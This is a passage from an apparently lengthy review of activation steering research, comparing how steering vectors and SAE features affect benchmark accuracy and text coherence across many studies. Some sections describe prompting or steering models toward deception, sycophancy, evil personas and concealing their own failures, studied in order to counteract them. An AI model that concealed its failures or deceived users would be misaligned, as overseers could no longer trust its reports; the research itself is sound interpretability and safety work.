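The 8B model's accuracy fell from 0.662 to 0.463. Missing tags would account for the entire loss if about 30 per cent of its responses lacked one, since (1 − 0.30) × 0.662 ≈ 0.463. For the 70B model, the figure would be about 16 per cent. The 8B model's typical coherence score was about 2 out of 5, which makes a figure like 30 per cent believable.

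Accuracy figures alone can't distinguish a model that becomes incoherent halfway through a response and never answers from one that finishes its reasoning and picks the wrong option. These are different problems, though a missing answer is still a failure for the user.

Sprejer and colleagues argue that steering disrupts reasoning as well as writing, because coherence and accuracy were correlated at about 0.30 in both models. But a correlation of that size means coherence accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in whether an answer was right. Missing tags would also produce some correlation by themselves, since they were most common in incoherent responses. The correlation is therefore compatible with damaged reasoning but is weak evidence for it.

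Auto Steer is also rather different from Anthropic's bridge demonstration, which strengthened one feature with a definite subject. Auto Steer changes several features at once to produce a manner of writing. Sprejer and colleagues tested it only at its recommended strength, and they say a weaker setting might have kept more of the accuracy. Their result is therefore a good measure of how much accuracy a user of the tool would have lost, but a poor guide to whether steering has to reduce accuracy that much.

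### Losses from a single feature

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, had already found large losses in accuracy from changing one feature. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse more harmful requests. To find a feature to change, they asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and looked at which SAE features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They clamped candidates to a high value one at a time and chose the one that increased refusals most reliably.

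They then tested general ability with MMLU, TruthfulQA (which asks about common misconceptions) and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems). For comparison, they tried a system prompt, a standing instruction to the model, that told it to consider safety.

| | Harmful requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 83.5% |
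| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

O'Brien and colleagues checked the benchmark answers for refusals and found none, so refusals do not explain the drop in accuracy. Sensitive subject matter does not explain it either, because accuracy fell in every broad category of MMLU, including mathematics.

On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far more often than any other. Always choosing C would score roughly 25 per cent, so part of the fall to 36.0 per cent may come from a preference for that letter. But such a preference can't explain the fall on GSM8K from 82.5 to 35.6 per cent, because GSM8K isn't multiple choice.

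Like Sprejer and colleagues' prompts, the system prompt reduced accuracy little but also had a weaker effect. A third method, which allows a fairer comparison, uses the same system prompt but makes some of the model's attention components concentrate on it. This raised refusals to 91.6 per cent, close to the result of clamping the feature to 10, and MMLU accuracy fell to 56.3 per cent. Two different interventions inside the model therefore had about the same effect on refusals and lowered accuracy by about the same amount. This suggests that SAE features may not be unusually harmful. Forcing the model's internal processing by any method might reduce accuracy, at least when the effect has to be this large.

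To check whether the losses were limited to refusal, O'Brien and colleagues also strengthened a feature for Western philosophy. The model then brought up philosophy in response to unrelated prompts, a fixation much like Golden Gate Claude's. Benchmark accuracy could fall further than with the refusal feature. In one answer, the steered model claimed that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

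The researchers repeated the refusal experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. Clamping a feature to 2.5 lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0 to 59.1 per cent and raised refusals of harmful requests from about 60 to 80 per cent.

### Results that look much better

Other researchers have found almost no loss. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, needed to know whether steering damaged their models in general, since the paper is about a more specific effect. In an appendix they report MMLU accuracy for six models. They steered each towards and away from three behaviours, using subtraction vectors at 1.5 times their original length, and concluded that performance was "virtually unchanged", with changes typically below 5 per cent. The results for each model are more varied than that:

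| Model | Without steering | Lowest with steering | Highest with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.6% | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama 7B | 59.6% | 51.1% | 56.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 46.1% | 42.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 78.2% | 75.0% | 78.4% |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7% | 81.1% | 81.4% |

In Llama, all six vectors lowered accuracy, by 6 points on average and 8.5 at most. These losses matter, but they are much smaller than those with Auto Steer. The larger Qwen models lost between 0 and about 3 points, which is the best evidence in the appendix that steering can reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all.

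The results in two of the other rows are weak evidence about steering. Gemma scored 22.0 per cent in every condition, which is below chance, so the test couldn't detect any loss of ability. The identical scores suggest that it may have been giving the same letter each time. Without steering, Qwen 7B scored 20 points lower than its 3B sibling, but it improved in five of six steered conditions, once by 12.3 points. The largest gain came from steering away from self-awareness, which seems unlikely to improve a model's knowledge of law or chemistry. More likely, the unsteered model was answering in a format that the scoring didn't accept, and steering happened to change the format.

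Li and colleagues also ran TriviaQA, a test of factual recall in which the model has to supply the answer. Each of the four Qwen models had the same accuracy, to a tenth of a point, with every vector and without one. Because the same vectors moved one model's MMLU score by 12 points, it seems more likely that the steering had no effect on the answers in this test than that recall is completely robust to steering.

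"Typically below 5 per cent" fairly describes the changes, but it is weak evidence that steering is harmless, because the average combines models that steering barely affected with one that it made worse and two whose scores are hard to interpret.

Three further results suggest that steering at modest strengths lowers accuracy only slightly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that Panickssery and colleagues found that adding or subtracting a vector once, at its original length, lowered MMLU scores by only a couple of points. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested steering towards moral concepts on 2,000 MMLU questions and describes the models' capability as preserved over the whole range of strengths. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering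 Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty kept the score within about 3 points of the unsteered score.

Another method in that last study, used on the same model for the same goal, lowered accuracy by 16 points. It was meant to steer the model only when the activations looked dishonest, but neutral text fell on the dishonest side of its threshold, so it also steered the model on ordinary exam questions.

### Strength

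Differences in steering strength probably explain much of the disagreement between these studies. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, clamping the feature to 10 lowered the model's MMLU score by about 10 points, and raising the value to 12 lowered it by another 23. A researcher who had tried only one of these values would have reported either a moderate drop or a collapse. Values below 10 had little effect on the text, so only a very narrow range steered the model while keeping accuracy tolerable.

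In Louapre's test, Llama's coherence broke down over a similarly small range of steering strengths. But these studies use different units of strength, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

The number of tokens steered also matters. Anthropic steered the question as well as the answer, and notes that this may affect how the model interprets the question. If steering starts with the answer, the model's interpretation of the question stays intact, at least in the vectors for the question's tokens.

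Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, turns the problem round and starts from the accuracy a user is willing to lose. He steered four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, which makes 56 combinations. For each strength α he measured the change in accuracy on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. He took the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for each test k, written L_k(α), and accepted a strength only if

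min L_k(α) ≥ −ε

where the minimum is over the three tests and ε is the permitted loss. Among the accepted strengths, he kept the one with the largest effect on the behaviour and tested it on new questions.

With a permitted accuracy loss of 1 point, the procedure chose no steering in 32 of the 56 combinations. With 3 points, it found a usable strength in 55, and 44 of those stayed within the limit on new questions. Steering is therefore often possible with a small loss of accuracy, but its effects were modest. Across all the selected strengths, the probability of the answer that matched the intended behaviour rose by an average of about 12 percentage points when the model chose between two answers.

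The failures at the 1-point limit are partly due to sampling error. If steering changed the result on 8 per cent of 1,500 questions, with as many corrections as new errors, the true loss would be zero. But the standard error would be √(0.08/1,500), or 0.7 points, so the lower end of the interval would be more than a point below zero and the steering strength would fail. Raj acknowledges that the strict limit may reject harmless steering strengths for this reason.

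### The choice of feature

The evidence conflicts on whether the loss of accuracy depends on which feature is steered. Anthropic found one range of steering strengths that was safe for all 29 features it tested, but accuracy under Auto Steer varied from 25 to 61 per cent depending on the behaviour. In Phi-3 Mini, steering the philosophy feature could also reduce accuracy more than steering the refusal feature.

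Auto Steer sets the number of features and their values separately for each request, so "humorous" may have been steered more strongly overall than "concise". If so, apparent differences between behaviours are differences in steering strength. Anthropic made a cleaner comparison by changing one feature at a time on a common scale, but most of its features were closely related. A limit shared by ageism, sexism and political neutrality may not hold for other kinds of features.

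The model's size and the quality of the SAE may also matter. O'Brien and colleagues used a dictionary of 24,576 features, compared with about 34 million in Anthropic's, and they suggest that a larger dictionary could have given more precise features. In a small dictionary, a feature that seems to be about refusal may also represent many other things the model needs to answer a physics question.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts taken from SAE labels, many more than Anthropic's 29 features cover. They tested every method with an adjustable strength at a range of strengths. Their measures of side effects included MMLU and a harder mathematics benchmark. Side effects generally grew as the concept became more prominent in the text, and no activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly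 than prompting without doing more damage overall. Their measure of overall damage combines accuracy with fluency, safety and other things, so it doesn't show how much of the damage was lost accuracy.

### The format of the test

A model can answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, but a written solution to a mathematics problem takes dozens or hundreds of tokens. Steering affects each token and can introduce an error that later steps build on. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. It will solve 0.98¹⁰, or 82 per cent, of the problems. If steering lowers the accuracy of each step to 96 per cent, the model will solve only 66 per cent. That is a drop of about 15 points, compared with 2 points on questions that need only one step.

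Raj's results fit this. He had selected strengths that lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice tests by no more than 3 points, but at those strengths accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average. The gap is partly due to his procedure, which rejected strengths that did badly on MMLU but did not check GSM8K. He also used only 64 GSM8K problems, so each problem is worth 1.6 points, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations. The average is more reliable than the result for any single combination, but it is still rough.

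*Steering Under Compression* (2026) also relies mainly on GSM8K. It keeps MMLU as a secondary measure and calls it "dose-blind", apparently because MMLU scores don't change with steering strength. If that holds more widely, some of the reassuring results above reflect an insensitive test.

O'Brien and colleagues' results fit this pattern less well. Their model lost more points on GSM8K than on MMLU, but guessing alone scores 25 per cent on MMLU. Clamping the feature to 10 removed 23 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing on MMLU and 15 per cent of its GSM8K score. Clamping it to 12 removed 75 and 57 per cent. The preference for option C may explain the larger relative loss on MMLU. Errors don't accumulate in a short answer, but steering can still change the answer if it happens to favour one letter.

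Sprejer and colleagues' version of MMLU was closer to GSM8K than to an ordinary multiple-choice test, since the model had to reason at length and then include the tag. That alone could explain much of the difference between the 20-point drop they found and the drop of a few points that others report for the same benchmark. Moderate steering probably lowers accuracy by a few points when the model only has to pick an option, and by noticeably more when it has to write out its reasoning first. Any damage that neither kind of benchmark measures would be additional.

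### No score for the bridge feature

Nobody appears to have published a benchmark result for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It is not among the 29 features Anthropic tested, and outsiders can't run the test.

Anthropic's safe range suggests that Golden Gate Claude lost substantial accuracy, though this is a guess. The 2024 study refers to *Scaling Monosemanticity* for the details of its method, and that paper gives strengths as multiples of a feature's highest activation. If the study's steering factor is in the same unit, the tenfold setting commonly reported for Golden Gate Claude was twice the limit of 5, beyond which accuracy fell sharply. The limit applied even to the feature for Asian food, a subject about as concrete as a bridge. The philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini, the closest thing to a Golden Gate demonstration with benchmark scores, also points to a substantial loss.

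The transcripts give some reason to expect less damage. At a factor of 12, Claude lost track of the sentence about the nurse, whereas Golden Gate Claude kept responding to what users asked. Golden Gate Claude may have run at a lower effective strength than the comparison suggests, or the bridge feature may be unusually well separated from other features. A clear loss on MMLU still seems more likely than not, but it could be 5 points or 30.

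## How steering affects coherence, and attempts to preserve it

Accumulated errors can spoil ordinary writing, as they can a long mathematics solution, even when a model's multiple-choice score holds steady. If steering gave each token a 0.2 per cent chance of derailing the text, a one-letter answer would go wrong 0.2 per cent of the time, but about 45 per cent of 300-token answers (1 − 0.998³⁰⁰) would contain at least one such token.

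As with mentions of the bridge, one slip makes another more likely. If the first slip raised the chance of another from 0.2 to 2 per cent per token, the model would write an average of 500 tokens before the first slip and 50 before the next.

### Fifty behaviours compared

Auto Steer more than halved the coherence of Llama 3.1 8B, but only on written answers to exam questions. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested the same model on a much wider range of 50 behaviours. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for its opposite or something neutral, and paired each prompt with 20 questions. They took the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer 15 and added the resulting vector at 1 to 20 times its original length. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 0 to 100 for the behaviour, coherence and relevance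 to the question. For comparison, Bas and Novak simply told Llama and a larger OpenAI model which role to play.

The steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for the prompted ones. Relevance averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Bas and Novak report that the steered model often lost track of the question and turned entirely to the steered behaviour, much as Golden Gate Claude did.

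These averages cover all trials, so they may overstate how much coherence is lost at a well-chosen steering strength. Most behaviours were strongest at low to moderate strengths, while coherence fell steadily as strength increased and approached zero at the highest strengths. If the averages include the whole range, they include results from strengths too high for practical use.

How well steering produced the behaviour depended on the kind of behaviour:

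| Kind of behaviour | Steered Llama | Prompted Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering could produce double spacing but often failed to produce capital letters. Steering towards hallucination (making up facts) scored more than 60 points higher than prompting, but steering towards Marie Curie or a doctor scored 40 to 60 points lower.

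Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge. For example, steering towards Marie Curie might change the tone of an answer without making the model mention radium. Their conclusion seems too strong as a general rule, since Golden Gate Claude did mention the bridge's colour, cables and toll. But impersonating someone takes more than repeatedly bringing up a subject, because the model has to give the right facts in the right voice, whatever the user asks.

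The ranking of the other categories is also less certain than it appears in the table. In the experiment that varied steering strength, stock characters and formatting habits reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misalignment had lower peaks and began to decline at lower strengths. Public figures came last in both sets of results, so their position is the most certain.

It is hard to tell in advance which vectors will work. Bas and Novak tested whether a larger gap between the positive and negative examples predicted better steering, and found practically no correlation (−0.045) across the 50 behaviours. About ten examples were enough to find a direction, but vectors made from 100 or more contained less noise and could be applied more strongly before the model's text became incoherent.

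### Amplifying a trait and suppressing it

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B both towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser", a character who expects everything to fail. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers from 0 to 100 for the persona's trait and for coherence.

Strong enough steering in either direction damaged coherence, but coherence fell sooner and more steeply when steering amplified the trait. This held for all six personas in both models. Suppressing a trait moves the model towards the neutral replies it usually writes, while amplifying one moves it towards text it rarely writes, where later layers may have to process unfamiliar activations.

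In one example, the user asked how to recycle household items. The system prompt already told Qwen to be funny, and steering then added the humour vector on top:

| Strength (multiple of the vector) | Humour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

At a steering strength of 1, the model still gave numbered tips on recycling, but many of its jokes no longer made sense. The humour score had risen by about 3 points and coherence had fallen by 33. At 2.5, the answer was mostly the word "like", much as the Eiffel Tower model ended up repeating "E".

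The answer at 1.5 is the most informative because it got worse as it went on. It began with recognisable tips about paper and plastic bottles, then broke into half-sentences, and ended in a string of "like" and "no". The steering strength stayed constant, so the decline probably came from the text the model had already written. A single answer isn't enough to establish this, but one would expect such a decline if errors build on each other.

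Standard tests largely failed to measure the decline in coherence. MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5 per cent for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell only modestly, and coherence had already collapsed at lower strengths. Izawa and colleagues also measured the steered text's perplexity under the unsteered model, which is lower when the model can predict the text more easily. In Qwen, perplexity rose about equally in both steering directions, but coherence fell more in one direction than the other.

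The MMLU result may partly reflect which tokens were steered. The persona tests steered only the tokens of the answer. A model predicts the first token of its answer from the last token of the prompt, so if MMLU was run the same way, steering had little or no chance to change the chosen letter.

Perplexity has a different weakness, which is that repetitive text can score well. Once a text consists of "like, like, like", the model might give another "like" a probability of 90 per cent. Perplexity over that stretch would be 1/0.9, or about 1.1, which is a lower and therefore better score than good prose would get. Perplexity can therefore rise while a text is breaking down into a loop, then fall once the text is repeating.

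### Steering three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the vector contained noise, because subtracting residual stream activations also picks up unintended differences from every earlier layer. They therefore looked for where the persona first enters the stream.

They computed a persona vector at the input and output of each part of every layer and compared the directions. In Qwen, the direction in the residual stream changed sharply after the attention step of layer 20 and then stayed nearly constant. In Llama, the same happened at layer 14. The attention step has around 30 heads, each of which adds its output to the stream. They scored each head by the dot product between its contribution to the persona vector and the heads' combined contribution. The same three heads scored highest for almost every persona.

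One experiment tested whether the attention heads mattered by telling the model to adopt a persona and setting the output of high-scoring heads in several layers to zero. The persona largely disappeared, while coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. Removing random heads had no such effect.

They then steered only the three heads. If oᵢ is the output of head i, fᵢ is its persona vector and Wᵢ is the matrix that turns its output into a contribution to the residual stream, the steered contribution of the three heads is

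Σ(oᵢ + αfᵢ)Wᵢ = ΣoᵢWᵢ + αΣfᵢWᵢ

The last term doesn't depend on the text, so steering the heads is the same as adding one fixed vector, ΣfᵢWᵢ, to the residual stream just after the attention step. In these two models, the method therefore provides a better vector, although Izawa and colleagues present it as a better place to steer. The vector leaves out whatever the other heads and earlier layers had contributed, which fits their explanation that noise causes the damage. It also means that the residual stream is a good place to steer if the vector is clean.

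They measured the benefit as the strength of the trait that each method could produce while coherence stayed at 80 or above, averaged over a range of coherence requirements from 80 upwards. They calculated this score in two ways, and the table gives the lower figures for amplifying a trait:

| Persona | Qwen, residual stream | Qwen, three heads | Llama, residual stream | Llama, three heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
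| Evil | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| Sycophantic | 9.6 | 31.5 | 19.1 | 23.0 |
| Hallucinating | 26.0 | 59.8 | 27.3 | 25.6 |
| Humorous | 10.7 | 40.8 | 5.5 | 47.1 |
| Loser | 3.6 | 9.5 | 10.9 | 23.2 |
| Passionate | 90.0 | 92.8 | 83.4 | 93.1 |

Steering the attention heads instead of the residual stream raised the average score across the six personas from about 24 to 39 in Qwen and from 25 to 36 in Llama. The residual-stream figures are for steering at the end of the layer, the most common place. Steering the heads made a large difference to humour but hardly any to the passionate persona in Qwen, which residual-stream steering could already produce in coherent text. Neither method made either model noticeably evil at a coherence of 80.

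The gains were greater when steering suppressed a trait that the prompt asked for. In Llama, the suppression score rose from 42.5 to 99.8 for evil and from 13.7 to 89.2 for hallucination. By the higher version of the score, the three heads were the best of five places to steer in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama.

When the researchers amplified harmful personas, steering the heads sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than steering the residual stream did. Such heads may also be harder to find in larger models, because they were spread over several layers in Gemma 3 12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. But Gemma stayed coherent even at the steering strength where the trait was strongest.

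### Pushing only when the text calls for it

Even a cleaner steering vector acts on every answer, so conditional methods restrict when it acts and let unrelated requests get an ordinary reply. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced one such method, CAST, which uses a second vector to represent a condition, such as the request being harmful. CAST adds the steering vector only if the prompt's activations are similar enough to this condition vector. It checks the condition once, while the model reads the prompt, and its success depends heavily on the similarity threshold. When the condition is met, CAST steers at full strength at every step of the answer, so it does nothing to keep that answer coherent.

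Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, vary the push from token to token. They train a simple classifier on texts with the unwanted behaviour and on neutral texts. For each token it gives a number h between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the activation belongs to the unwanted kind. With an ordinary added vector, their formula reduces to

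x becomes x + hαv

The steering applied to each token is scaled by h, so a token with h = 0.9 gets nearly the full push and one with h = 0.05 gets a twentieth of it. For example, ordinary steering towards pears makes the model mention pears whatever the prompt is about, while the scaled version does so only when the prompt concerns fruit. Applied to Golden Gate Claude, such a method would have limited mentions of the bridge to answers about topics like bridges or sightseeing, removing the fixation and so protecting the pretzel recipe.

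Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, go further and select which individual numbers within each activation to change. Their method first discards the numbers that don't reliably differ between texts with and without the unwanted concept. At each token, it then changes only the remaining numbers whose current values are more typical of texts with the concept. If a number averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in other text, with the same spread in both, the method doesn't change it when it is below 1.

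They added this selection to both conditional methods and tested the results on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Their version of MMLU records the average probability that the model gives to the correct option:

| Method | Gemma 3 4B, toxic replies | Gemma, MMLU | Qwen 3 1.7B, toxic replies | Qwen, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 0.586 | 6.42% | 0.539 |
| CAST | 3.70% | 0.570 | 3.56% | 0.550 |
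| Scaled push | 3.52% | 0.573 | 4.06% | 0.545 |
| CAST with selected numbers | 2.14% | 0.569 | 2.12% | 0.546 |

Combining the scaled push with selected numbers worked best in Gemma, where it cut toxic replies to 0.48 per cent while staying within the same limit on lost capability. The two conditional methods performed about equally well on their own, although Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues had reported that theirs outperformed CAST.

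Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove everyday concepts such as football, clouds and babies from a model's text, which is the reverse of creating a fixation. In Gemma, CAST reduced the concept's score to 65 per cent of its unsteered level, and selecting numbers reduced it to 49 per cent. In Qwen, the figures were 67 and 61 per cent.

Fereidouni and colleagues found that steering reduced performance only slightly, but their tests were very unlikely to detect a collapse in long answers. Besides using MMLU, they measured how well the steered model predicts sentences from Wikipedia. In that test the model gets the correct preceding words at every step, even if it predicted them badly, so its own errors never become context. They also used steering to suppress a behaviour, which Izawa and colleagues found to be safer than using it to strengthen one.

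Other methods make the change depend on the activation's current value. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) changes selected numbers in proportion to their size, replacing xᵢ with xᵢ + γᵢxᵢ, where γᵢ is larger for numbers that distinguish the wanted behaviour better. With γᵢ = 0.5, a value of 4 rises to 6 and a value of 0.2 rises to 0.3, whereas a fixed vector would add the same amount to both. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes a similar method called SADI, as well as a version of Angular Steering that rotates an activation only if it already points towards the feature. This conditional rotation would strengthen a topic the text is already about, but would work poorly for introducing a new one, such as the Golden Gate Bridge in a recipe.

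### Steering some tokens in a long conversation

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* gives the most direct test of selective steering on long text. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a malicious system prompt with instructions either to conceal its own failures or to dismiss people in distress. They then tried three ways of steering the model back to honesty or compassion.

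The fixed method adds the same vector to every token's activation. The other two first compare the activation's position along the steering direction, ρ, with m, the boundary a classifier has learned between good and bad behaviour. Both leave tokens at or above m unchanged. For a token below m, the target method moves ρ to a set value typical of good behaviour, while the mirror method adds 2α(m − ρ), so tokens further below m get a larger change.

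For example, with m = 2 and α = 1, the mirror method moves a token at 1.5 to 2.5 and a token at −3 to 7, and leaves a token at 4 unchanged. The target method, with a target of 5, moves both low tokens to 5. A fixed push of 4 moves all three tokens, including the one that needed no correction.

An OpenAI model, GPT-oss-120B, graded the answers from 0 to 100. The last two columns give the fall in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, from an unsteered score of 82.2 per cent:

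| Llama 3.3 70B | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU loss, honesty | MMLU loss, compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 | – | – |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 | – | – |
| Fixed push | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 | about 13 | about 7 |
| Target method | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 | 16 | 4 |
| Mirror method | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 | 3 | 0 |

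All three methods restored much of the good behaviour while producing fairly coherent text. Their coherence scores are similar partly because the researchers accepted only settings that kept at least 90 per cent of the well-prompted model's coherence. Selective steering mainly improved accuracy, but the target method was less accurate than the fixed push when steering towards honesty.

The mirror method lost the least accuracy but also restored less honesty, so part of its advantage may come from a weaker effect. That doesn't explain every result. In Qwen3.6-27B, the mirror method restored more compassion than the fixed push (78 against 71), and coherence was 95 for both. In the same model, it again restored much less honesty (54 against 80).

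MMLU was the most sensitive of the three capability tests in this study, whereas Izawa and colleagues found that it barely changed. The difference may come from which tokens each group steered. The figures in the table are for steering the whole text, including the exam question. Steering only the answer raised Llama's coherence by about 2 points when the goal was honesty, but honesty reached only 38 to 42 because steering did not counteract the malicious prompt while the model read it.

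The researchers then ran whole conversations, with an unsteered copy of the model playing the user. In 20 five-turn conversations, the simulated user questioned the model about a failure it was supposed to conceal. In 40 ten-turn conversations, the simulated user was in emotional distress.

All three methods restored the wanted behaviour throughout. Coherence also held up with every method over the five turns about honesty. Over the ten turns about compassion, it declined with the fixed push but held up with the target and mirror methods.

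The methods differed more clearly in how much repetition they produced. The researchers counted how many sentences closely resembled one from an earlier turn and how many four-token sequences recurred. The fixed push produced the most repetition across turns, followed by the target method and then the mirror method. Within single replies about compassion, the share of repeated sequences under the fixed push rose from about 4 per cent to 18 per cent by the ninth turn. It rose less with the target method and stayed level with the mirror method.

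Conversations get more repetitive as they get longer, even without steering, because there is more earlier text to repeat. But the model repeated itself more with fixed steering than without it, and steering that is harmless in a single answer can still degrade a long conversation.

### How far to trust the graders

Nearly all of these coherence scores come from another language model, but the scoring criteria differed between studies. Izawa and colleagues reserved a score of 100 for answers with no hallucinations or other signs of confusion. Bas and Novak's score covered logical consistency and fluency, and they graded relevance separately. The conversation study's score covered fluency, structure, grammar and relevance. A score of 89 in one study therefore can't be compared directly with a score of 49 in another.

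Some definitions of coherence also penalise the steered behaviour itself. Under Izawa and colleagues' definition, a model successfully steered to hallucinate should lose points, however readable its answer is. Their "loser" persona has a similar problem. At a strength of 2.5, it gave a user who had missed a deadline a long answer, with a great many fillers, saying that nothing could have been done. The judge gave this answer 37.1 for coherence. The answer does ramble, but a defeatist might well talk that way, and the score can't distinguish damage to the model from a good performance of the role.

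Izawa and colleagues compared their judge with people. Three annotators read 60 pairs of answers and picked the more coherent one in each. Their choices matched the judge's 91.7 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. But every pair combined an answer that scored above 80 with one that scored between 10 and 30. The result supports using the judge to detect obvious collapses, but it is little evidence that an answer that scores 82 is better than one that scores 78, and the comparison of steering methods depends on a cut-off at 80. Even on these easy pairs, agreement was only 80 per cent for the evil and loser personas. The annotators were not native English speakers, which could have lowered agreement on odd phrasing.

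Bas and Novak raise another concern, that a judge may reward caricature. An answer that displays the trait in every sentence is easy to recognise, so it may score higher than a subtler, more realistic one. This would inflate trait scores at high steering strengths and make the trade-off with coherence look better than it is.

The conversation study used other measures to support its judge's scores, though most of them test something narrower than coherence. Steered answers were most similar to those of the well-behaved model at the same layers where the judge gave the best trait scores, which supports the choice of layer. The researchers also used the unsteered model to measure how natural the steered text was, but only over the first 50 tokens, which would miss an answer that became incoherent later. The same judge also compared answers in pairs, so those comparisons could have repeated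 its biases.

The repetition counts are more useful than the coherence scores because they can be computed without a judge. In the conversations about honesty, all three methods had coherence scores close to those of the honest model, but the fixed push still produced the most repetition. A reply can be fluent, grammatical and relevant while repeating what the model said two turns earlier.

High coherence on one set of prompts may also not carry over to others. In a further test, the researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B away from toxic language. With the fixed push at a strength of 3, replies to prompts that invited abuse scored 90.5 for coherence, close to the well-prompted model's 93.5. The researchers also ran AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the steered model's answers to ordinary instructions with the unsteered model's, so 50 per cent means no loss. With the push at the same strength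 but applied three layers further up, the steered model won only 6 per cent of the comparisons.

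## Effects that a feature's label does not predict

A steered model can stay fluent and still change in ways that the feature's label does not predict. The label seemed reliable in the case of Golden Gate Claude because the feature is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made Claude write about the bridge. Together, these observations seem to show that the feature represents the bridge.

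Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, define part of a model as representing a concept if it becomes active when the concept appears in the input, and if changing it changes the role the concept plays in the output. The feature used in Golden Gate Claude met both conditions, but only at the top of its activation range and beyond. The demonstration did not show whether the label also fits at weaker activations, with weaker steering or in other contexts, or whether steering changed anything unrelated to the bridge.

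### The bridge feature when it is weakly active

Templeton and colleagues rated how well a feature's name fitted samples of text, from 0 if the feature had no relevance to the text to 3 if it cleanly identified it. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post whose author had also worked on SAEs, points out that at the bridge feature's median activation, the text is "irrelevant" to the bridge by this measure. Only very strong activations fit the name. The author estimated by eye from a graph that these make up less than a tenth of the total.

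The post compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". It also explains that the published examples hid the problem because Anthropic sampled them from evenly spaced levels of activation. For example, if activations ranged from 0 to 10 and nine in ten were below 2, five equal-width bands would give four sets of examples from the strongest tenth and only one from the rest.

The weak activations matter little for a demonstration that clamps the feature far above its normal range, but they matter more for someone who wants to use a feature as a detector. The post's example is a feature for errors in computer code, which is also active on many things that are not errors. A detector with a low threshold would constantly raise false alarms, and one with a high threshold would miss errors that activate the feature weakly.

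In a reply, a commenter accepts part of this criticism but suggests weighting each activation by its size, because removing weak activations increases a model's prediction error less than removing strong ones. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on 90 tokens and 20 on 10 others. With this weighting, the strong activations would count for 69 per cent of the total (200 out of 290) instead of 10 per cent.

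The same commenter thinks weak activations could still carry meaning in combination. For example, a later part of the model might respond to the sum of the bridge feature and a positive-sentiment feature. Someone who knew only what the bridge feature does at high levels would not understand what happens when both are weakly active. Something like deception could then be spread over weak activations of several features with unrelated names, and switching off any one of them would also disrupt other computations. As evidence against this, the commenter mentions that when Anthropic switched off the code-error feature while Claude read faulty code, the model predicted the output of code without the error. In that case, a single feature seems to have been mostly responsible for the model's response to the error.

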